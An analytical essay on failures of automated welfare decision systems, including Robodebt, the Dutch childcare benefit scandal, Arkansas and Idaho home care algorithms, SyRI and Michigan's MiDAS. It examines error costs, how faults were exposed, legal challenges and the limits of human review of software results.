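*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a critique of software that makes decisions by predicting people's futures, explains why a rough proxy does more damage in benefits decisions than in research. Social scientists use proxies to study groups, whereas an agency applies them to individuals. Income averaging gets the total yearly income of 100,000 recipients exactly right but can still be wrong about most recipients' incomes in most fortnights.

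The Dutch case fits this pattern less well. Parents with changing hours or several childminders had more paperwork to lose, but a family with a regular life could also misplace a receipt. The job seekers' cancelled payments don't fit it at all, because the official knew what had happened but the software had no step for deciding what to do about it.

### Errors that cost the agency nothing

None of the six calculations included the harm that a wrong result would do. Wrongly refusing R370 to someone with no food involves the same sum as wrongly paying R370 to someone with a hidden wage, and the refusal appears in South Africa's budget as a saving. Australia's *Government Response* to the Robodebt inquiry quotes the Royal Commission's verdict that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

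In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) observes that people who build predictive models commonly assume a wrong decision harms everyone equally. He describes how Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to measure the harm of detention by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it.

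An agency could ask similar questions about benefits, such as how many undetected overpayments of A$500 are as bad as one false debt of A$7,000. Robodebt's designers did not ask such questions, and the Royal Commission found that they had not consulted any outside welfare group about how the scheme would affect people.

Two of the governments had made some allowance for hardship, but in the Netherlands the "intent or gross negligence" label then removed it, and in Australia the cancellation software did.

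Savings targets rewarded errors in three of the systems. Robodebt's budget depended on finding debts. The Dutch finance ministry would fund extra checks only if undue payments fell by the same amount. The South African Treasury bases the grant's budget partly on the previous year's spending, so wrongful refusals help to justify a smaller budget.

The link is weaker for home care. Limited budgets hold down everyone's allocation, but a formula can also give people too much, and hours rose for 43 percent of Arkansas recipients. Davy reports that the Australian aged care minister defended the new assessments by saying the previous system had misallocated A$4 billion. Davy accepts that this may be true, but argues that correcting such errors is different from building a system that older people can understand and question.

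Saving money is unlikely to be the reason job seekers' payments were cancelled. DEWR later paid compensation averaging about A$1,445 a person, and at that rate the 985 cancellations saved only about A$1.4 million over more than two years.

### Who had to correct the error

All six agencies left much of the work of correcting errors to the people affected, who were often badly placed to do it. In Idaho, the disability that entitled a person to help could also prevent them from appealing when they got too little. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia record anything likely to affect a person's ability to deal with its demands, and that staff speak to the person before removing a vulnerability marker from their record.

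Shifting this work back to the agency costs money. According to Wang and colleagues, people can properly contest a decision only if they get an explanation, can see the data about them and have an accessible way to correct mistakes. Providing these uses up some of the savings that made automation attractive.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 disputes over AI systems. When a system tangibly harmed identifiable people, those people usually had to start the challenge themselves. Institutions' responses included restricting what people could contest and keeping the system opaque. Idaho's "trade secret" claim and South Africa's ban on new evidence had the same effects, although neither case involved much that most people would call AI.

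The job seekers are a partial exception, because DEWR reviewed the cancellations without waiting for complaints. They could hardly have challenged the missing discretion, since their letters didn't mention it. But people DEWR did not compensate still had to find old evidence themselves.

### One error, many people

Suppose 1,000 officials each decide 100 claims, and each official has a 5 percent chance of misreading the rule. About 50 of them will misread it and decide about 5,000 of the 100,000 claims wrongly. Now suppose one program decides all the claims and has a 5 percent chance of containing the same misreading. The expected number of errors is still 5,000, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000.

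The program also removes the benefit of a second opinion. A claimant who met one of the mistaken officials could ask another, who would have a 95 percent chance of reading the rule correctly. Running the program again gives the same wrong answer, much as South Africa's tribunal did when it repeated SASSA's checks. The claimant can't go elsewhere either. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that a government has a monopoly over many such decisions, whereas someone rejected by one lender can try another.

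Robodebt, the Dutch rule and South Africa's checks repeated an error on this scale. The vendor's mistake about cerebral palsy affected hundreds of people in Arkansas, and the lack of discretion affected 964 job seekers. Nobody has established how many Australian home care levels are wrong or whether the errors share a cause.

A shared error is easier to correct once somebody admits it. Australia could cancel and refund the debts based on averaged income together because the same method had produced all of them. Scattered mistakes by 1,000 officials would have been much harder to track down.

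### Unnoticed and deliberate omissions

The missing step in the job seekers' case and the vendor's coding mistakes in Arkansas were accidents. By contrast, the Dutch cabinet refused a hardship clause that its advisers recommended, and Toeslagen chose the strict reading of the law after its lawyer offered a milder one. SASSA kept using a bank check that it called blunt in its own reports.

Robodebt's planners knew they were using averaging but left it out of the cabinet proposal. The proposal no longer mentioned a need for legislation, yet the number of planned reviews had not changed and the expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Partly because of these figures, the Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved thought the method had changed.

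The ministers on the cabinet committee had much less information. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio in that budget. Officials who understood the method had made a choice, and the committee approved the scheme without being told about that choice.

Even Robodebt contained an apparent oversight. The Royal Commission found no sign that anyone had considered what evidence was needed to charge the 10 percent recovery fee.

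Officials can also avoid finding out whether a system has a fault. Social Services left its lawyers' advice in draft, and Idaho's department, on legal advice, stopped testing its budget tool during the court case. Officials in both cases had reason to suspect a problem but did not seek an answer they might have had to act on.

There may be a good reason for a deliberate omission. The Australian health department, for example, wants consistency from fixed home-care levels, and people who object to the missing override have to answer that argument. A software test would not settle this disagreement, although in the job seekers' case a test against the statute would have exposed the missing step.

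Sometimes officials leave out a consideration because they have not yet had to decide whether it matters, not because they overlooked or rejected it. Narayanan takes this argument from Charles Lindblom, who wrote in a 1959 essay that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract and learn what they prefer only by choosing between particular policies. Software needs those choices in advance. Probably no one in Arkansas ever decided that a missing foot should count for less than a sore one. The question arose when the assessor visited, but by then the formula was fixed.

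### Would bad law have done the same harm?

One objection to blaming automation is that harsh rules hurt people whether a person or a computer applies them. The Dutch case supports this, because the courts upheld the repayment demands and the risk model did not calculate them. The Arkansas case does too, because a nurse with a printed flowchart could have put Bradley Ledgerwood in the same group and given him the same 32 hours.

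But the law was better than the software in the cases of Robodebt and the job seekers' cancellations. If the agencies had followed the law, they would have prevented most of the false debts and many of the cancellations.

Automation also let agencies apply a bad method to more people. Robodebt processed cases about 52 times as fast as the old manual reviews, even though no one had properly evaluated the 2015 trials and the online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared.

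Less contact with staff explains only some of the harm. Robodebt was designed to avoid telephone calls, and South Africa required people to apply online. In the two American states, the job seekers' case and Australian home care, people still spoke to an official or assessor, but the conversation could no longer change the outcome in the way that mattered.

Automation can also make it harder to say who is responsible. Davy uses the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a morally serious decision by attributing it to an algorithm. Tammy Dobbs's assessor could tell her only what the computer showed, although state officials had chosen the number of hours for her group.

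Without software, some people would have got less help or none. South Africa's grant would be very hard to run with paper files. So the fair comparison for a faulty system is the best system the government could actually run, which in South Africa would probably still rely heavily on automation.

### Can a rule weigh everything?

Even if it is unfair to ignore the timing of income or the source of a deposit, agencies are arguably not obliged to weigh everything about a person, because decisions made that way would be arbitrary and easy to game.

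*When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes two meanings of "arbitrary", following Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. Decisions can be inconsistent, so that similar people get different results and nobody can plan around the decisions. They can also lack a good reason, even if they are consistent. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent, but shoe colour has nothing to do with speed.

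Software can avoid the inconsistency seen among American disability judges and still apply a rule that has no good basis. Robodebt gave identical debts to people with identical records, but their average income was no evidence that they had been overpaid.

People can also game fixed rules. A South African who knows the R624 limit can ask to be paid in cash. Wang and colleagues give the example of a proposed American score for allocating kidneys, which favoured patients likely to gain the most years of life. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, so people with kidney disease would have had less reason to look after their kidneys.

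Discretion can favor people who speak up for themselves well, and much depended on this skill in the job seekers' cases that the Commonwealth Ombudsman reviewed. But removing discretion may only hide it. Narayanan cites research in which front-line officials altered the information they entered so that the software would produce a result they considered just. An override with a written reason is easier to check than false information entered into the software.

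Most of the repairs in these cases can be made with fixed rules, without an official weighing everything. A rule can use actual fortnightly earnings, or reduce a Dutch parent's benefit in proportion to the costs she cannot prove. It can also exclude money held for a relative, although checking whose money it is takes work. Open-ended judgement matters most when the relevant facts are hard to list in advance, as with unusual disabilities or the decision to cut off someone's only income.

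Wang and colleagues cite the early American distribution of COVID-19 vaccines as an example of a rule that combined several values. Health workers came near the front partly because they faced the greatest risk and partly because they had earned it, and older people came before younger ones because they were more likely to die. People could see which group they belonged to and argue about the order. Under a ranking by predicted risk of death, they would have learned only when their turn had come. However, when the categories are public, well-organised groups can win a better place than their need justifies.

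### The case against predictive decisions

*Against Predictive Optimization* is mainly about software that uses machine learning to predict something in a person's future and then makes a decision about them on that basis. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including tools that predict reoffending and child abuse. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight:

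- a good prediction may not show which action would help;
- the target is a poor proxy for the goal;
- the training data differ from the people the software is used on;
- individual lives are hard to predict;
- error rates differ between groups;
- people cannot effectively contest the result;
- people change their behaviour to suit the score.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such software should count as illegitimate until the people who deploy it show otherwise. In the 2024 journal version, they state their thesis more directly, arguing that the approach fails by its own standards.

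Most of the six systems fall outside this definition. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude hand-coded rules for welfare eligibility, which neither learn nor predict. Idaho's formula comes closest because it predicted each person's spending, though it used ordinary statistics. The Dutch risk model learned from examples, but it estimated whether an application was already wrong.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless use the Dutch scandal as an example in their online summary, writing that an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud and led to their debts. The Dutch evidence does not support this, because the debts came from the all-or-nothing rule, which predated the model.

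Several of the objections still apply to the six systems. Poor proxies, unrepresentative data and weak appeals caused harm without any machine learning, so an agency cannot avoid these problems by choosing simpler software. The objection that people's lives are hard to predict is less relevant. Australia's home-care tool has almost the opposite fault, because it leaves out decline that an assessor can confidently foresee.

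The gap between prediction and action matters for anyone who wants to replace these rules with something more sophisticated. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is struggling and the other because she is moving to another city, but extra teaching would help only the first. Similarly, accurately estimating that a family has been overpaid does not show how reclaiming the money would affect them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap, and Narayanan recommends its overview of methods for estimating the effects of a decision.

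Wang and colleagues' argument that the deployer must justify the system is persuasive for all six cases. They say this matters more when a government makes the decision, when people have no alternative and when the consequences are severe, all of which are true of a benefits agency. Their rule would put the burden of proof on the agency before launch, whereas Robodebt put it on recipients afterwards. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would do other serious harm. Arkansas faced that problem after a court stopped its algorithm.

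Meeting the demand would not settle whether the government had the right to use the system. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that critics of automated decisions rely on underdeveloped ideas of legitimacy. According to Stone's summary of the paper, these critics often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness or efficiency. The summary then turns to theories of why a state may rule at all, such as consent and democratic authorisation.

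Robodebt and the job seekers' cancellations lacked democratic authorisation, because Parliament had required something else. The Dutch reclaims are harder to classify, because the courts upheld a rule that the legislature does not seem to have intended. If the legislature had openly voted for that rule, the reclaims would have had better authority but would have been just as harsh.

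## What exposed the failures, and what missed them

Most of these systems kept running for years after someone warned about them. The table gives the dates. A finding counts as authoritative if a court, tribunal or ombudsman made it.

| System | Start | First documented warning | First authoritative finding of fault | End or change, and who forced it | Warning to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
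| Robodebt | 2015 | Late 2014, government lawyers | By March 2017, tribunal | November 2019, Federal Court cases | 5 years |
| Dutch childcare benefit | 2005 | 2004, Council of State's advice on the bill | March 2017, highest administrative court, for one group of parents | October 2019, the same court | 15 years |
| Arkansas home care | January 2016 | May 2016, the department's own review | 2016, federal court, on how the state made the change | May 2018, county court | 2 years |
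| Idaho home care | About 2011 | 2012, lawsuit | March 2016, federal court | Replacement still unfinished in 2026, federal court | 14 years so far |
| South African grant | August 2020 (bank check) | September 2020, SASSA itself | January 2025, High Court | None while the government appeals | Over 6 years so far |
| Job seekers' payments | April 2022 | September 2023, outside lawyers | August 2025, Ombudsman | July 2024, DEWR, after legal advice | 10 months |
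| Australian home care | November 2025 | February 2026, a member of parliament | October 2026, Ombudsman | None yet; a limited review process is due in January 2027 | 10 months so far |

The length of each delay depends on which warning it is counted from. The Dutch figure starts in 2004, when the Council of State advised that a hardship clause was crucial to preventing "grave injustices" (Bouwmeester, 2023, *System failure in the digital welfare state*). The delay is ten years if counted from 2009, when the state's lawyer called the strict reading merely arguable. For the job seekers, it is more than three years if counted from April 2021, when Services Australia asked about the draft bill.

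Thorough inquiries also make delays look longer, because they find earlier warnings. The Robodebt and Dutch inquiries could demand internal papers, which contained warnings from before the launch. Nobody has searched South Africa's files in the same way, so an earlier warning may exist there.

Courts forced four of the five changes in the table. The exception is DEWR, which had little to lose by stopping its cancellations because they had saved the government far less money than officials expected Robodebt to save.

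### What each channel could see

The agencies mostly measured their own output, and these measures could look fine even when the decisions were wrong. Human Services counted completed reviews and money saved, Idaho pointed to average spending, and DEWR tested its software against its own business rules.

Complaints were often the earliest outside sign of failure. A person who complains may know a fact that the database lacks or the software ignores, such as that they were a student for half the year. The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) reports that Louise Macleod, a senior official in the Ombudsman's office, said increases in complaints are always a red flag. But people complain only about what they notice, and the job seekers could hardly have noticed that discretion was missing.

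Front-line staff see many cases, so they can tell a pattern from a one-off mistake. The Centrelink worker who spoke to a journalist in January 2017 had seen many cases in this way. But managers decide what happens to warnings that stay inside the agency, and nobody passed the Dutch legal specialist's memo of March 2017 to the state secretary.

Legal aid lawyers also see patterns, because people with the same problem come to the same office. They can use a lawsuit to get documents, but the work is expensive. Johnson and colleagues report that the Idaho team spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time, about a year's work for one full-time lawyer. Arkansas recipients found out what an algorithm did when their own benefits were cut, but lawyers can sometimes act before a launch. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and outside researchers worked with home care nurses, who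 filled in assessments to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.

A tribunal checks whether the evidence in a file proves the debt, which can't be determined from a count of completed reviews. A court can go further by ordering an agency to disclose its method and by issuing a ruling that settles the question for everyone. But a court can also entrench a mistake. Bouwmeester writes that the highest Dutch administrative court consistently overruled lower courts that interpreted the childcare law more leniently. In 2021 the Council of State acknowledged that it had long failed to identify the systemic failures inside Toeslagen.

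An ombudsman doesn't need a plaintiff and can compare many files, but an agency may decline the recommendations. In 2013 the Dutch National Ombudsman described what debt recovery did to vulnerable benefit recipients, and in 2015 reported on the need to consider individual circumstances. For a long time only a few members of parliament did much about these reports.

Journalists can reach people with power over an agency. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department decided to stop using software that predicted child maltreatment, after four years of piloting it, according to Johnson and colleagues. A US senator had contacted the department right after the story appeared. Press coverage of Robodebt had a weaker effect. Australia's Department of Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to improve how it worked for recipients, then resumed it after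 the Ombudsman's report that April, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

Freedom-of-information requests can uncover documents that no individual appeal would, but they are often slow. Justin Warren, a technology expert, asked in 2017 for documents about the decision to set up Robodebt. The dispute outlasted the government that created the scheme, and the tribunal ordered the release of just one of the twelve documents still contested, according to Grata Fund, which supports public interest litigation. Australia's health department released its home-care emails more quickly, the year after officials wrote them, but it blacked out most of the legal discussion.

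Parliaments can question ministers and change the law. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry of 2020 did much to reveal the full extent of the scandal. Before that, Bouwmeester writes, the government had routinely refused members' requests for information, saying it was protecting "personal opinions on policy". Parliament had also made things worse after the Bulgarian fraud case, when both chambers unanimously passed a tougher anti-fraud law within six months. The state secretary had warned that the law could hurt innocent people, but most members asked for even stricter provisions.

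### Why winning a case changed so little

A successful challenge often corrected one person's result without changing the method, as when Arkansas restored Ethel Jacobs's hours and Human Services cut Masterton's debt to zero. Pi and colleagues call this strategic concession, in which an institution makes exceptions for the people who challenge it while resisting a wider audit.

The government had a financial incentive to concede Robodebt cases rather than face a binding ruling against income averaging, which would have put the whole A$1.763 billion it had claimed at risk. About five in every 10,000 unlawful debts reached the tribunal. If those debts were of average size, conceding all of them would have cost the government roughly A$0.9 million.

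Terry Carney, who worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, said Human Services commonly "rapidly appealed" adverse decisions when a major government policy was at stake, according to The New Daily (2023). The department never did so over Robodebt, although about four in five of the tribunal decisions that took a position on averaging questioned its legal basis.

The tribunal decisions were not published, so a recipient preparing an appeal could not easily find out that others had already won. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission recommended a system to alert departments to tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues, and another to publish decisions.

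Published precedents help only if the higher court gets the law right. Dutch parents' cases reached the top court, but for most of the 2010s each ruling there made the next parent's case harder to win.

### Checks that never reached the fault

DEWR's tests could find departures from its business rules but not errors in the rules. To catch the missing step, someone had to write a test from the statute that entered a person who had no excuse but whom the official wanted to spare, and check whether the payment continued.

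Lawyers can find problems that software tests miss, if officials ask for their advice and act on it. The New Daily (2023) reports the Royal Commission's conclusion that Robodebt's unlawfulness would probably have come to light in early 2017 if Christian Porter, then the social services minister, had promptly asked his department for advice on the scheme's legislative basis. The department did get advice from outside lawyers in 2018, but left it in draft.

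A watchdog can miss even the fault it is looking for if the agency it is investigating misleads it. According to Royal Commission findings that the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, Social Services misled the Ombudsman about the 2014 legal advice and withheld the instructions its lawyers had worked from. The department claimed that the advice concerned a different proposal, and the instructions would have shown that this was false. The Royal Commission also found that pressure on the lawyer had influenced the new opinion the department supplied in 2017.

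The Ombudsman's office could still have overcome this by commissioning outside legal advice. An independent lawyer would have needed little more than the Social Security Act and a description of averaging, neither of which the department could hide. The Royal Commission criticised Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, for not commissioning that advice, which it called a failure to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation". It found that his report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times.

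The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations in 2026 because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Disclosure was still slow in 2024, when DEWR stopped the job seekers' cancellations and took more than four months to tell the Ombudsman's office.

### Three studies of contested algorithms

Johnson and colleagues' 2024 study is best read as history, since most of the software it covers is older than today's AI systems. They used news reports, court papers and other public records to build a timeline for each of 40 campaigns against an algorithm. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms by the time of writing. Typically, someone discovered the algorithm or its harm, and critics investigated, publicised their findings and argued with the owner. The owner then repaired the algorithm, abandoned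 it or kept using it. Owners who abandoned an algorithm had to deal with its past decisions.

Most owners who gave up an algorithm did so by choice, some within days. When a court or regulator forced them to, it took much longer, often years. Consumer products such as chatbots were withdrawn faster than software that governments used on people who might not know it existed. Software was also harder to drop when other procedures depended on it, as the backlog in Arkansas showed.

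The systems' owners rarely reviewed past decisions. Arkansas settled with three plaintiffs for $460,000, but hundreds of other people with similar benefit cuts received nothing.

Pi and colleagues examined how institutions respond when people contest AI. They collected 87 candidate cases from an incident database, earlier research and the news, and kept 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution. One researcher coded all the cases and two others each checked half. The responses fell into six groups: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who could bring a challenge, defending the algorithm as the best choice, keeping it secret, and making small or late concessions.

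Arkansas used several of these. For example, officials argued that the plaintiffs had to exhaust the department's own appeals before going to court, but the state supreme court rejected that argument.

To challenge a system, people first had to trace the harm to an identifiable decision. If they won, they then needed someone to enforce the outcome. Four of the disputes ended within a year, including those over Britain's algorithmic exam grades and Stanford University's distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. In all four, the harm was obvious and the institution had an easy alternative. Idaho's claimants traced the harm and won in court, but enforcement has dragged on for years.

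In a March 2026 study, Stewart asked whether people who challenge algorithmic decisions are more likely to win if they have access to the evidence. The study covers 168 legal challenges between 2012 and 2025, in 19 countries and in fields that include hiring, housing, credit and government benefits. Stewart counted challengers as having access if they had at least the system's outputs, or could infer patterns from aggregate data. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

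| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some or full | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Explanations made no visible difference to whether challenges succeeded. Among challengers with access to evidence, the success rate was 94 percent both for those who received a detailed explanation and for those who received none. The four people who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence all lost. A person can understand why a formula gave her 32 hours and still be unable to show that it used the wrong inputs.

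Access probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two success rates. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a case already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges this and does not claim that access causes success. The group without access is also very small, with 11 resolved cases, or 13 by another count in the same paper. If every ongoing challenge with access failed and every one without it succeeded, the success rates would be 72 percent with access and 64 percent without. That outcome is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on a few dozen cases.

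The only success without access came through politics. In 2021 California's unemployment agency reversed mass lockouts after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

Robodebt recipients won at the tribunal without seeing any code, because the burden of proving the debt was on the department. Stewart's sample may miss many such wins, since administrative appeals are hard to find in legal databases.

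### The failures nobody has found

All three studies draw on disputes that left a public record, and the six benefits systems are known because of such disputes. Suppose 100 benefits programs each contain a serious fault. Complaints expose 30 of the faults, lawyers expose 10, and the other 60 never come to light. A researcher who studies only the 40 known cases will conclude that complaints uncover 75% of faults, when they uncover 30%.

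The hidden faults probably differ from the known ones. A program may never face a lawsuit if it underpays 50,000 people by two dollars a week, or if it wrongly turns away people who cannot read the refusal letter. The job seekers' case nearly stayed hidden, because the lawyers who noticed the missing step were advising DEWR on something else.

For the same reason, the table of delays cannot show how well oversight usually works. It leaves out faults that staff quietly fixed within a week and faults that have run for 20 years. An agency could learn more by drawing a random sample of its decisions and paying someone independent to decide each case again from the statute and the person's circumstances. The sample would include people who would never have complained.

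### SyRI: stopped without a proven victim

A Dutch court stopped SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a welfare fraud detection system, without first having to find people it had harmed. SyRI combined records from the tax authority, benefits agencies, municipalities and other bodies. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how a central bureau replaced people's names with codes and compared the data with a risk model. The bureau then restored the identities in suspicious cases and sent those cases to the social affairs ministry to investigate. One indicator was a couple who lived together but had reported different addresses.

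Civil-society organisations and a large trade union sued the Dutch state over the SyRI legislation. Dutch judges may test an Act of Parliament against human rights treaties but not against the constitution, so the claimants relied on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Both sides agreed that the legislation interfered with that right but disagreed about whether the interference was justified.

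In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, the Dutch government's system for detecting welfare fraud. The judges accepted that the state could legitimately use new technology to fight fraud. But the legislation allowed officials to combine 17 broad categories of data, and the state kept the risk model secret even from the court. The judges found the legislation too opaque to establish that the intrusion was necessary and proportionate. They also saw a risk of discrimination, partly because officials had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods.

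Secrecy therefore counted against the state, whereas Stewart's challengers usually lost when they could not see the evidence. Johnson and colleagues say the SyRI ruling concerned an algorithm that falsely predicted fraud by thousands of people, but van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report no such finding. The court judged the legislation, so it did not need to count SyRI's errors.

Even this route was slow. The data protection authority and the Council of State both criticised the plans in 2014, but the government largely ignored their criticism and parliament passed the legislation without debate. The judgment came about six years later. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. The system had apparently never been very good at finding fraud, so the government lost little by giving it up.

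The ruling applies only to SyRI, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a similar system could survive if the state were more open about it. The court's objection to secrecy also wouldn't have helped Esther much, the mother who owed €18,000 over a missing receipt. The rule that produced her debt was public, because the country's highest administrative court had set it out in its judgments for years.

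## Whether human review and hardship clauses protect people

Most proposals for repairing these systems would bring back an official to check the software's results or make exceptions when they are too harsh. Some evidence about checking comes from Michigan, where the unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, some by software alone and some after an investigator had looked at the case.

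### How MiDAS inferred intent

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people it had overpaid and to decide whether they had lied. The state was short of money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors found it had failed to collect fraud penalties for over three years.

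The fullest description of MiDAS is in Judge Batchelder's partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a Sixth Circuit federal appeals decision. The software opened a case when a former employer objected to a claim, or when wage records suggested someone had worked while on benefits. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread each total evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt later did with yearly income. Someone who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 in March appeared to have earned $100 in every week of the quarter.

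MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that never mentioned fraud. The first question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and the software ignored the answer "No". The second asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits.

| Response to the second question | What the software concluded |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed or reported for them | Fraud |
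| No payment had arrived when they reported, they gave net pay instead of gross, they misunderstood the reporting, or they thought the employer did it | Overpayment by mistake |
| "Other" | Nothing; the case left the automatic process |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |

Nobody could answer that they had qualified for the money. A federal investigation later found that most automatic fraud findings were against people who had not replied. MiDAS searched six years of records and sent letters to whatever address it had, so many of these people had probably never seen the letter.

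The penalty was four times the benefit, so a person who had received $400 owed $2,000 in repayment and penalty. With interest at 1 percent a month, the debt reached $3,232 after four years. The agency seized tax refunds and wages to collect it, and three of the four plaintiffs in the case went bankrupt. The plaintiffs lost against the two supervisors they had sued because the majority found that no clearly established law forbade the procedure in their circumstances. The majority did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

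Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The next month, the US Department of Labor told it that an automated system is not allowed to determine fraud.

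### Checking the two error rates

Accounts of MiDAS often say that the computer was wrong 93 percent of the time on its own and 44 percent of the time when staff took part. The 93 percent figure comes from an early batch of cases and was reported in December by Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* says reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases.

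The Associated Press (2017) reported the 44 percent figure in May, when the agency had reviewed about half of the cases involving staff. The agency's announcement that day, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), gives 6,872 reversals in 14,454 cases, or 47.5 percent. The agency published the final figures that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

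| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

So the fair comparison is between 85 percent and 44 percent. If the whole early batch was computer-only, reviewers reversed about 74 percent of the other computer-only cases.

These figures measure how often findings of intent to defraud were reversed, not how often the debts were false. The questionnaire was supposed to establish that intent. According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases the person had received too much but had not meant to defraud anyone.

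The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that the investigators caused it, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. People who ticked "Other" left the automatic process, while people who never opened the letter stayed in it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) reports that the cases involving staff also included contact with the claimant, so investigators may have had better evidence and a different mix of people. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions, and it left out of the review 4,955 cases that people had already appealed.

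In the interim review of cases involving staff, 72 percent of the reversals happened because the agency had averaged quarterly wages, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. Without those reversals, the rate would have been about 13 percent instead of 47.5. Most of the errors investigators let through came from accepting this bad method of calculation, and better evidence of weekly wages would have prevented them. Some of the claimants in these cases may really have worked while claiming benefits, since the agency reversed a case whenever the employer did not supply weekly figures. Another 15 percent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

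Michigan later required staff to review every fraud accusation, but a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that he still got calls every day about similar problems. Complaints clearly continued under the new requirement, though one lawyer's calls can't establish an error rate. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr.

### What people do with a computer's advice

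Experiments can separate the effect of advice from the effect of the mix of cases. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group worked alone, and the others saw suggestions that looked like a chatbot's. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could choose how many were wrong.

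| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers often failed to catch bad advice. On the questions that caseworkers without suggestions found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds. Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, those who saw only correct suggestions still got 35 percent wrong, compared with 78 percent for those who had no suggestions. Once the suggestions were about 80 percent accurate, further improvements helped caseworkers less and less.

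These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. An official who could consult the policy manual might do better. But the result is a problem for any agency that expects its staff to catch errors and leave correct decisions unchanged.

Whether review helps depends on how often the software is wrong. Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong results a reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right results the reviewer spoils. The net gain is

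*c* × *e* − *s* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 percent of the wrong results and wrongly changes 5 percent of the right ones. If the software is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, the reviewer corrects 3 and wrongly changes almost 5, which leaves claimants slightly worse off. If the software is wrong in 85 cases out of 100, as MiDAS was in its fraud findings, the same reviewer corrects 51 and wrongly changes fewer than 1.

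This calculation counts every error equally. An agency that thinks a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful payment could let one reviewer change a result in the claimant's favour and require a second opinion for any change against them.

### Time, information and authority

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. If an official can accept a result with one click but must write a page to change it, some wrong results will stand only because correcting them takes more work.

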